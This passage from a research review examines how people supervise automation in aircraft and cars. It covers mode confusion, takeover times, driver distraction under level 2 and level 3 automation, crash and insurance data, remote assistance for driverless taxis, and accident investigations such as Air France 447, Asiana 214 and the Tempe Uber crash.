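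Rushby argued elsewhere that most reported surprises came from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could describe it, rather than from a user's particular false belief. If so, a formal check may be most useful for finding rules too complicated for anyone to follow.

### Which level is the car driving at?

If a car offers manual driving, level 2 and level 3, the driver has to know which is active to know whether to keep watching the road. The driver can mistake one mode for another in six ways, and the dangerous ones are generally the three in which the driver believes the car is doing more than it is. A driver who believes that level 3 is active when the car is at level 2 may read a message while nobody watches the road. The reverse mistake mostly wastes attention, although the driver may struggle with the steering if the car turns unexpectedly.

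In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson had 16 people use all three options on a public highway. The car was a "Wizard of Oz" vehicle, in which a hidden person did the driving that participants attributed to automation. This let the researchers study levels of automation without building them, though the hidden driver might not have handled the car as a real system would. Participants thought aloud as they drove, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

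Some participants switched off level 2 by accident, and some were confused about which mode they were in after disengaging level 3. This confusion is especially risky when level 3 ends, because the next mode determines whether the driver must resume steering or only watch the road. A driver who wrongly expects level 2 to take over might leave nobody steering the car.

The study shows that people make these mistakes on real roads, but 16 drivers are too few to estimate how often. It also cannot show that having several levels caused the mistakes, because no comparison group drove a car with only one automated level. Participants were new to the car, so some of the confusion might disappear after a few weeks of use.

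More recently, Novakazi et al. (2025) described drivers who thought a level of automation was off when it was active, and cited several earlier studies in which drivers of cars with multiple levels were unsure which mode they were in. They also noted persistent gaps in drivers' understanding of what the systems can do. Because of these gaps, a driver who knows from the display that level 2 is active may still believe that it allows them to look away.

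Drivers' confusion about automation levels is hard to measure. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, called for more discussion of how robust the usual assessments are. Asking drivers which mode is active may prompt them to look at the dashboard and correct a mistake they would otherwise have kept making. Watching what drivers do avoids this problem, but a driver who looks at a phone in level 2 may believe that level 3 is active or may know the rule and ignore it. The first driver needs a clearer display, but the second probably does not. Researchers therefore need to compare what drivers believe with what they are doing and which mode the car is in at that moment, ideally without alerting them to the question.

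### Whether autonomy adds modes or removes them

Manufacturers often add new automation alongside the old, so more capable machines can have more modes. With *n* modes, there are up to *n*(*n* − 1) direct changes from one mode to another, or six for three modes and 20 for five. Machines that do more by themselves also make more of these changes without a command. In the imaginary autopilot, only the automatic change to Hold could leave the pilot with the wrong mode in mind. Removing it would keep the pilot's model correct, but the aircraft would climb past the selected altitude unless the pilot intervened.

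More modes also take longer to learn. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's investigators argued that pilots need more time to understand a more complex system clearly, and cited an estimate that they need about 800 flying hours to understand the extent and limits of their knowledge of a new-generation aircraft. Flight 148's captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot had 61. Neither had flown an aircraft with a flight path angle mode before the A320, which was the first to have one.

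But more automation can also remove a setting that people get wrong. The crew of Flight 148 had originally planned an instrument landing system approach, in which the autopilot can follow a radio beam down towards the runway. While it did so, they would not have needed to enter a descent angle, so they could not have entered one in the wrong mode. They would still have had to make sure that the autopilot was following the beam.

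A car that drives itself everywhere could remove the need to track modes altogether. Its software might still switch between ordinary driving and an emergency stop, but a passenger with no duty to drive could safely ignore the change. Confusion about who is driving would then be worst in cars that divide the driving differently at different times, which fits the prediction that problems peak while a person must still take over. A car that drives itself only on motorways would not be past that peak if its owner still had to drive the rest of the way.

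The risk of mode confusion depends less on the number of modes than on how many mode changes the user has to notice and how easy each one is to miss. If a car changes mode much less often, its driver may miss fewer changes overall even while missing a larger share of them, though each mistake could do more harm if it takes longer to discover.

Better displays can reduce mode confusion without making a system less autonomous. After the Strasbourg crash, the A320's display changed to show a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-3300", which is much harder to mistake for 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot could still do everything it had done before. Because displays, training and pilots' experience usually also change between generations of aircraft, it is difficult to attribute differences in confusion to autonomy.

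Few studies vary autonomy and measure mode confusion directly. Sarter and Woods studied aircraft with different amounts of automation, but the aircraft differed in many other ways, and the road studies mostly observe people using one combination of levels. Researchers could test the effect more directly by giving similar drivers cars with the same display and the same level 3 system, and offering level 2 in only some of them. They could test uncommanded mode changes separately by keeping the modes the same and varying how often the car switches between them by itself. So far, the evidence supports the claim that particular designs confuse people, but it does not show that mode confusion generally rises with autonomy.

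## Drivers supervising automated cars, in simulators and on the road

Driving is probably the best test of whether supervision gets worse as machines do more, because the job stays much the same while the car takes over more of it. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver still steers. At level 2 the car steers too, at level 3 the driver no longer has to watch the road, and in a driverless car nobody has to take over. Researchers have plenty of evidence on the earlier steps and much less on the later ones.

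### From cruise control to automatic steering

Drivers' behaviour seems to change most when the car takes over steering. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviewed simulator and road studies to compare manual driving with these two kinds of automation. Its "highly automated" category covered any system that controlled both speed and steering, so it included cars that would now count as level 2.

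| Measure | Manual driving | Adaptive cruise control | Speed and steering automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, as drivers rated it (0 to 100) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a display in the car (manual = 100) | 100 | 112 | 261 |
| Share of time using a DVD player, in one simulator study | 2.6% | 4.0% | 32.5% |

The workload figures average the results of 32 studies, and the display figures those of 12. Cruise control only slightly changed workload and the number of tasks drivers completed, while automatic steering roughly halved workload and more than doubled the number of tasks. De Winter's team attributed the larger effect of automatic steering to drivers no longer having to look at the road and correct their course at least every three seconds. People who steer by hand have to do this, so they have little time for anything else.

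Not every study tested all three conditions, so differences between drivers or simulators may explain some of the gap. But the jump comes at a slightly different point from the one we would expect from the laboratory research. Onnasch and colleagues suspected that people become more vulnerable when automation starts choosing actions, whereas keeping a car in its lane mostly involves carrying them out. For drivers, whether their remaining tasks make them look in the right place may matter more.

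Automation can raise or lower drivers' awareness, depending on what they do with the attention it frees. In a military convoy, 12 drivers told to spot as many targets as possible found 47 per cent of them with automation and 39 per cent without. In a small simulator study, drivers who also had to do visual tasks were less likely to notice things such as sheep and police cars at the roadside when the car drove itself (63 per cent, against 77 per cent when they drove).

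In most of the reviewed studies, drivers responded to emergencies more slowly with automation than without it. In one simulator study, 43 per cent of drivers with automated speed and steering failed to avoid a braking car, compared with 22 per cent of those with cruise control, but each group had only 18 drivers. Another study found almost no difference, with 25 of 44 drivers responding when the fuller automation failed and 27 of 44 when cruise control failed.

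The amount of warning had a clearer effect. When automation failed two seconds before a bend, all five drivers in one study left the road, even though an alarm sounded. Drivers who had five or seven seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle generally avoided it. De Winter and colleagues concluded that almost everyone crashes when automation fails unexpectedly and leaves very little time, but copes when the warning is timely. An experimenter can therefore produce nearly any crash rate by changing the warning, which makes it hard to say how much worse drivers get with automation in general.

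### Takeover time is not takeover quality

Researchers most often measure takeover time, which runs from a takeover request or a critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers about 85 metres in that time.

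Drivers took an average of 2.14 seconds at level 2 and 2.80 seconds at level 3 and above. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for differences such as the urgency of the situation and the kind of warning. It predicts the natural logarithm of takeover time, and moving from level 2 to level 3 or above adds 0.285 to that logarithm. Takeover time therefore rises by a factor of

*e^0.285 ≈ 1.33,*

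or about a third. In a typical urgent scenario, the model predicts 1.62 seconds at level 2 and 2.15 seconds at the higher levels. Holding a phone or another device raises the second figure to 2.71 seconds.

The extra half-second may reflect the study conditions rather than a loss of ability. Studies of level 3 usually gave drivers another task and more time to take over, as the definition of level 3 implies, and Zhang's team thought this might explain the longer times. Within studies that varied the time available, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time. They may use that time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. An earlier review of 11 studies, cited by Zhang's team, concluded that drivers with more time available take over more slowly but better.

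Suppose a car gives its driver seven seconds' notice of a blocked lane. One driver brakes hard after 1.5 seconds without looking behind and is hit by the following car. Another checks the mirror, waits for a gap and changes lanes after four seconds. The first driver did better if judged only by takeover time. To compare the quality of takeovers, researchers need to measure things such as how hard drivers braked or swerved, whether they checked for traffic, and how close they came to a collision.

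Averages also hide the drivers most likely to crash. If 19 drivers take 2.5 seconds and one takes 12.5, the average is three seconds, within the seven-second limit, but the slowest driver hits the obstacle. Some studies made this problem worse by leaving out drivers who never responded.

Repeated testing is another reason to think that published takeover times are too short for ordinary driving. People took over about a second faster the second time than the first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. The speedup resembles the first-failure effect in the complacency experiments. An owner whose car has driven without trouble for six months is more like a volunteer on the first trial than on the second, and is probably less prepared than a volunteer who knows that something is going to happen.

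### Watching the road and still hitting the obstacle

Fast reactions also depend on the driver realising that the car will not deal with the problem. To test this, researchers at Volvo Cars had 106 drivers supervise highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car on a test track (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*). The lead car then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag.

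Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it did not prevent these crashes either. The drivers had apparently expected the car to brake or steer, and realised too late that it would not. In terms of situation awareness, they perceived the obstacle but failed to anticipate how the car would respond.

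Overtrust is a more plausible explanation than complacency, because those drivers were checking. A camera monitoring their gaze would not have detected the problem, since they were looking ahead.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between looking and acting. In this simulator experiment, 48 people drove through a town, sometimes by hand and sometimes with hands-off level 2 automation. Pedestrians walked towards the road and oncoming cars signalled to turn. In half of these events the pedestrian or car then entered the driver's path, and in the other half it stopped.

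When the hazard did enter their path, drivers noticed it about equally early with and without automation, but reacted later with automation. On average, they first braked or steered 0.58 seconds before a pedestrian from the left became a danger when driving manually, and 0.39 seconds after with automation. The delay was 0.64 seconds for a pedestrian from the right and 1.05 seconds for an oncoming car. Drivers with automation also had less time left before a collision when they reacted.

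These drivers had no reason to expect help, because the researchers had told them that the system could not detect hazards. But the delays may partly reflect the instruction to keep the automation on as much as possible, since slowing early for a pedestrian who might stop meant disobeying it. Drivers reacted less often to pedestrians who stopped at the kerb, which suggests that they were waiting to see if they had to intervene. The researchers counted any steering movement of more than two degrees as a reaction, so they may have included some ordinary steering in the manual drives. Each drive lasted only nine minutes and contained a hazard about every minute, so a long, uneventful journey cannot explain the delays.

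### Workload and wandering eyes at level 2

Many of the studies above tested cars more automated than those most people own. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) compared only manual and level 2 driving, using 41 studies with 1,482 participants. About half of these studies took place on real roads.

The table gives their results in standard deviations. A positive number means the measure was higher with level 2 automation than in manual driving. An effect of about 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

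| Measure | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side activities, simulator studies | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side activities, road studies | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Workload hardly differed, whereas the 2014 review found a large fall. That review used drivers' own ratings and included more highly automated cars, while Vasta and Biondi also used reaction times and physical measures such as heart rate. Supervising level 2 automation also takes effort. Drivers rated level 2 as easier when they had a side task in both conditions (a difference of 0.58), but the difference was not significant without one. Automation may therefore feel helpful mainly to drivers who are also trying to do something else.

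Results on workload differed between individual studies. In one road study, 32 drivers found level 2 automation more demanding than driving by hand, and in another, only drivers who had used such systems before found it easier. Slow reactions to a test signal can mean either that driving is taking up attention or that a bored driver's attention has wandered, so researchers cannot interpret them without another measure.

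The finding that drivers looked away more with level 2 is more solid. It held when Vasta and Biondi examined glances outside the instrument panel separately. They found signs of publication bias (journals publishing striking results more readily than null ones) for workload and side activities, but not for this finding. However, how much drivers looked away does not show how dangerous the glances were, since ten half-second glances at a screen may be safer than one five-second glance.

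Three simulator samples showed a large increase in side activities, but seven road samples showed no significant increase. People may behave better when a crash could hurt them, or when an experimenter is in the car, as one was in many of the road studies. The averages also combine people who had used level 2 for an hour with people who had used it for months, and some studies suggest that behaviour changes over that time.

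### A month with the same car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have lent people cars to study how drivers disengage while using automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a level 2 system. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel.

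Drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. By then, letting go of the wheel completely was over 12 times as likely with Pilot Assist on as in manual driving, though from a low base. In later data from the same Volvo model, drivers had both hands off for less than 1 per cent of their time on motorways and similar roads, whether automation was on or off.

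The later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), covered 29 drivers in three groups. Two groups became more distracted or more likely to let go of the wheel in their second fortnight with Pilot Assist than in their first. The third was highly distracted throughout. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, its members were doing something else for more than 30 per cent of the time the system was on.

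The third group's behaviour may reflect the software, the training or the drivers themselves. Volvo had updated the software before this group drove, and an earlier update had made the steering assistance cut out less often. In training, researchers had stressed the system's benefits to this group and its limits to the others. The drivers may also have had different habits. Over all their motorway driving, including the parts without automation, the third group spent 9.4 per cent of the time on hands-free calls, compared with 1.4 and 0.3 per cent in the other groups. With nine or ten drivers in each group, a few who phone very often can change the result.

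A trial with Tesla's Autopilot, also a level 2 system, shows in more detail what drivers learn. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by sensing whether they turned the wheel slightly. If they did not, it displayed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

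The drivers set off 3,858 reminders in more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot, or about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, Fast Company Middle East reported. Only 16 reminders ended in a lockout. Over the month, drivers set off more initial reminders and spent more time looking away and doing other things. They also responded faster and set off fewer of the more serious warnings, changes that on their own would look like better supervision.

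Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned the sequence of warnings and when it left them free to do other things. A driver who knows that the car will wait before doing anything unpleasant can read a message, nudge the wheel and carry on reading. Response time then improves while attention to the road gets worse. The researchers analysed only the moments around reminders, so their results do not show how attentive the drivers were during the rest of the month. The software dates from 2021 and 2022, and drivers may have developed different habits with later versions.

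### Familiarity or a different kind of driver

The Volvo trial gives fairly good evidence that familiarity changes behaviour. It compared the same people in the first and second fortnights, so some drivers' fondness for texting could not explain the rise. People might also have forgotten about the cameras over time, but that should have affected manual driving as well, and the rise was larger with Pilot Assist.

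Studies that compare experienced users with beginners provide weaker evidence. Vasta and Biondi described two road studies in which drivers with previous experience of level 2 automation did more secondary tasks, or looked more at a screen, when the system was on. Experience may have made them relax, but people who buy such a system may also be those who most want to do other things while driving. A comparison made on a single day cannot separate these two explanations.

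Longer studies have found mixed results on whether drivers do more side activities with automation on. In one that followed 19 drivers for up to a year, drivers looked away from the road more often and for longer with automation on. They were not more likely to do visual side activities overall, though they were more likely to browse on a phone. In another project, a 30-person sample did more visual and manual side activities with level 2 automation, but a 120-person sample did not.

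Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they use it mostly on empty motorways, they may look away more because the road is empty. To address this, one study in Vasta and Biondi's review had 30 people drive for six to eight weeks, partly in a mode the researchers assigned and partly in whichever mode they liked. In the assigned drives, they did about as many side activities with level 2 as without it, and they did fewer when they could choose the mode. This suggests that some of the difference between modes in everyday use comes from the situation, but it is only one study, and its drivers knew they were being filmed.

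Many drivers probably pay less attention as they get used to level 2 automation, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. None of these trials followed a large group of new owners for several years, so researchers cannot say whether attention keeps falling, levels off, or recovers after a fright.

### What insurance claims and crash rates show

More distraction would matter less if the automation prevented more crashes than the distraction caused. Insurers have the largest record for checking this. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, collects claims for about 85 per cent of private passenger vehicles in the United States.

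Automotive Fleet reported that BMW and Mini cars from the 2013 to 2017 model years with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 13 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 per cent fewer. Neither BMW's level 2 system, Driving Assistant Plus, nor Nissan's equivalent, ProPILOT Assist, brought a further significant reduction.

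These data could easily miss a real benefit. As IIHS pointed out, the claims do not record what kind of road a crash happened on or whether the system was running. Suppose that a fifth of claims come from motorways, that drivers have the system on for half of those miles, and that it prevents 30 per cent of the crashes that would otherwise happen while it is on. Total claims would fall by only

*0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3 per cent.*

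A change that small is hard to detect among thousands of scrapes in car parks. Manufacturers also sell several features together. HLDI noted that Nissan always paired its cruise control with a system to stop cars drifting out of their lane, so it is hard to tell what each contributed.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked for a hidden benefit in police-reported crashes instead. *Convenience or safety system* (2024) compares rear-end and lane-departure crashes per mile on motorways and similar roads, where drivers are most likely to use level 2 systems. BMWs with level 2 did not crash significantly less often than those with only lane-departure prevention. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist did crash less often than those with only the simpler safety features.

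However, the Nissans with ProPILOT also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or below, where their drivers would rarely have had it on. The system is therefore unlikely to explain the difference on those roads. The cars' owners may have been more careful, or the cars may have differed in some other way, and either could also explain the advantage on motorways. This is the same problem of who chooses the technology, but here the comparison on slower roads provided a way to check for it.

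The study therefore found no convincing evidence that these level 2 systems prevented crashes beyond what emergency braking and lane-departure prevention already did, nor did it find that they caused more crashes. Distraction may have cancelled out a benefit from the automation, or both effects may have been small. We cannot tell which without knowing how often drivers failed to intervene. The newest car in the study was from 2019, so the results are weak evidence about level 2 cars on sale in 2026.

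### Level 3: permission to look away

At level 3, drivers are allowed to look away from the road, so doing so is no longer complacency. The main human risk becomes a slow or clumsy return to manual control. The car must also detect when the driver needs to take over. If it misinterprets the road and gives no warning, the driver may not be watching to catch the error.

The central design question is how much notice the driver needs before taking over. Reviews that Zhang and colleagues cited suggested that less than seven seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver and that ten is probably enough. These figures are averages from experiments, and Zhang's team warned against using their own meta-analysis to set a safe limit. In a handful of studies, takeover took more than a second longer when drivers had their eyes closed beforehand. Few experiments have included a driver who was soundly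 asleep.

Drivers given more notice take much longer to resume control. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took over after 19.8 seconds on average. That delay is acceptable when the car can predict the handover a minute ahead, as at a motorway exit, but not when a lorry has just shed its load. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 kilometres an hour and 361 metres at 130 kilometres an hour, so a faster car has to detect a hazard much farther away to give the same notice.

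This may help to explain why manufacturers began with slow traffic. Mercedes-Benz began selling a level 3 system in Germany in 2022, but at first drivers could use it only on motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour. A car at that speed can also stop in its lane more safely if the driver does not respond.

Researchers know very little about how owners behave in level 3 cars. When Vasta and Biondi searched the literature in May 2024, they found only one road experiment that compared level 3 with manual driving. Simulator studies can measure how quickly people put down a phone, but not how they respond to takeover requests after a year in which every request was routine. There are also no crash data comparable to those for level 2, so it is unclear whether level 3 is safer.

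### When there is no driver to take over

The largest record of driving without a human driver comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities. Its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million miles through June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, according to a company analysis reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo's injury crashes would have to be about 5.6 times as harmful on average to do the same total harm as the human drivers' crashes.

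This fits the part of the peak prediction that expects problems to fall once a person no longer has to take over. It does not show that problems peaked at level 2, because level 2 cars would then have to do more harm than cars that people drive by hand, and the crash data show no such increase. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, maintains them as a fleet and fits them with different sensors from those in a family car, so the difference in safety cannot be attributed only to removing the driver's duty to supervise.

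Driverless cars that do well on average can still have trouble in particular places. According to the same Fortune article, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later, Fortune reported, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

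People still supervise these cars remotely. Waymo's remote staff can advise a car when the situation is ambiguous, for example about which lane is open, while its software keeps control of the steering and brakes. Other staff help stranded passengers, speak to the police or decide to suspend service in an area. Their work has some of the features that Bainbridge worried about. A remote assistant joins a situation without having seen what led up to it, and cannot feel the road or look around freely.

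Remote assistants usually have a big advantage over a level 3 driver because the car can wait for an answer. A car stopped on a city street mostly causes annoyance, but one stopped on a freeway may be hit from behind, so the assistant has less time to answer and a wrong answer can do more harm. Remote help also depends on someone noticing the problem, and a car that misclassifies a closed road as open may never send a request for advice.

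Staffing is also a problem because many cars can need help at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car asks for two minutes of help once every ten hours. Those 100 requests an hour would keep three or four people busy. If a power cut put out the traffic lights and every car asked for help within ten minutes, answering them all in that time would take 200 people. With fewer staff, some cars would have to wait in the road, or staff would have to answer before they had looked properly.

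Waymo's crash rate includes any injuries caused by its remote staff's mistakes. It does not measure how often the staff approve a bad plan that happens to do no harm, or how well they would cope if each looked after many more cars.

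## Accident investigations in aviation and driving

Accident investigators can often work out what a pilot or driver supervising automation was doing in a particular accident, which crash rates don't show. They use flight recorders, interviews and, in some newer cars, a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. The people they study were in real danger and, unlike volunteers in an experiment, had no reason to expect a failure that day.

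### Air France 447: four minutes to diagnose a stall

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were supervising the autopilot. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected eight minutes after the captain had left. The co-pilots then had to fly by hand. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

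The co-pilot at the controls made inappropriate inputs and the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Neither co-pilot connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it. The crew never diagnosed the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, when the aircraft was already stalled, and had to work out what was happening without having seen how it began.

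This is good evidence of poor diagnosis and a poor return to manual control, but it is harder to show that supervising the autopilot caused them. FlightGlobal quoted the BEA as attributing the excessive inputs to startle and "the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", which suggests that the sudden handover mattered. But neither co-pilot had training in flying by hand at high altitude, so they might have struggled even if they had already been flying by hand when the readings failed. The BEA also examined other A330 and A340 flights that lost reliable speed readings in cruise. Those crews kept control, so relying on an autopilot cannot be the whole explanation.

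There is little sign of complacency, because the disconnection was obvious and closer monitoring beforehand would not have prevented it. Mode confusion may have played a part. When the readings failed, the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode in which they no longer stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. One co-pilot read the mode's name aloud, but that does not show that either co-pilot understood what it meant. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed became very low, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

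### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that had stopped controlling speed

Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that crashed while landing at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, is a clearer case of mode confusion. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster. The autopilot instead began a climb because the aircraft was below the altitude set on the control panel. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. The pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and an observer in the cockpit all missed the change.

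At 500 feet, the speed had just dropped to 137 knots, the correct approach speed, so a quick glance at it would have been reassuring. But the engines were idling, the speed was still falling, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. According to NTSB slides, the pilot monitoring called out "speed" and added power at 90 feet, when the speed was down to 110 knots. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

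Asiana said the pilots had reasonably believed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land safely, according to WGBH (2014). The evidence for a mistaken belief is therefore stronger than for Air Inter 148, whose pilots did not survive to explain what they had thought. The Asiana crew also failed to monitor the displayed airspeed, which the NTSB attributed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. So the accident was partly a failure to check, but fatigue and workload are reasons to be cautious about calling it complacency.

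The crew nearly corrected the autothrottle mode by accident. With the autopilot off, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time. Some pilots habitually turned both off and then one back on, but the 777's manuals did not include this practice, and this crew never had both off together.

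### Williston and Tempe: supervisors who stopped watching

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing the highway. Neither the car nor the driver braked, and the driver died. According to a footnote in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

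The sensor detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, but it could miss a light grip and did not record where the driver was looking. Stronger evidence of complacency comes from the NTSB's original investigation, which found that the lorry should have been visible for at least ten seconds, long enough for an attentive driver to react. Overtrust is also plausible, since the driver had posted a video crediting Autopilot with avoiding an earlier collision. The NTSB also criticised Tesla for letting drivers disengage from driving for long periods and use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

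On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross its path. The operator, whose only job was to supervise the car, had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the collision.

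The Tempe crash is probably the clearest case of complacency, because Uber was paying the operator to watch for this kind of error. It provides almost no evidence about how well the operator could have taken over, since there was hardly any time left to do so. Uber had also made safety depend more on the operator's attention. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software drove, added a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid false alarms, and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

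### San Antonio and Philadelphia: hands-free driving

In March 2026, the NTSB completed its investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Both crashes involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E that hit a stationary vehicle at night in early 2024. A camera in each car had recorded where the driver was looking just before impact, so investigators had much better evidence than in Williston.

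In San Antonio, the car was travelling at about 75 miles an hour before it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Honda had been in clear view for about 12 seconds. The car's driver had been following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen for a total of four seconds and at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds at a time. The car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

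BlueCruise gave no warning in the last five seconds before the crash because its timer allowed the driver to look away for five seconds and restarted whenever he looked at the road, even for a fifth of a second. The camera system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

The NTSB concluded that the driver had relied too much on the automation. It defined overreliance as using a system without monitoring it properly, or in situations it wasn't designed for. This definition describes behaviour and is closer to complacency than to overtrust. The evidence about what the driver believed is much weaker. The investigators inferred that he understood the system because he had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and seemed knowledgeable when he spoke to Ford. But Ford had designed the car's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65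 miles an hour, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention this. A driver who knew that he had to supervise the car might still have expected it to brake for the Honda.

A driver ahead of him, who was controlling her own speed, had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda. An attentive driver could therefore avoid it, but the man using BlueCruise might have failed to do so even without the system, because people also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand.

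The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation. The driver, who hit two stopped vehicles and killed two people, was going about 72 miles an hour in a 45-mile-an-hour work zone. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was around twice the legal limit. The camera system recorded her as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds before the crash, but a photograph showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E, the system classed looking at a phone there as looking at the road.

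The NTSB listed overreliance among the causes of this crash too, but its case is much weaker here than in the San Antonio crash. Alcohol, speed and phone use could have caused this one without any automation. The NTSB also wrote that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash, although it could not establish how much experience this driver had.

### What collections of cases add

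Endsley classified 26 accidents and incidents described in Gawron's 2019 review of aviation automation. Fifty-eight per cent involved out-of-the-loop or situation awareness problems, 36 per cent involved difficulty getting the automation to do what the crew wanted, and 27 per cent involved confusion about what it was doing. Some events had more than one of these problems. Endsley also counted contributing factors separately and found that someone had accidentally selected the wrong mode or switched the system off in 38 per cent of the events.

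These cases support Endsley's argument that out-of-the-loop problems also affect experienced people outside the laboratory. They do not show that such problems are twice as common in flight as confusion about the automation, because Gawron chose events that involved automation and had gone wrong. A crew that notices the wrong mode and corrects it will seldom appear in such a list. Assigning events to categories also requires judgement. Asiana 214, for example, could count as confusion, poor awareness or both.

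*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) cites Air France 447, Asiana 214 and a Tesla crash as cases in which people could not cope when automation failed. These cases support the claim that people sometimes respond badly to such failures. They cannot test the lumberjack effect, in which more automation makes those responses worse, because there is no comparison group with less automation.

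The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, sorted 467 crashes into three groups when it closed its main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. In 211, the car hit something in front of it although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In the other 145, the car left a slippery road.

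The first group fits complacency, out-of-the-loop performance loss or ordinary distraction, which cannot be told apart from the numbers alone. The second looks more like mode confusion. Turning the wheel could switch off the automated steering while the cruise control kept the car moving, so a driver might not have realised that nobody was steering. NHTSA concluded that drivers expected Autopilot to do more than it could. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, but crashes continued, so NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the recall had been enough.

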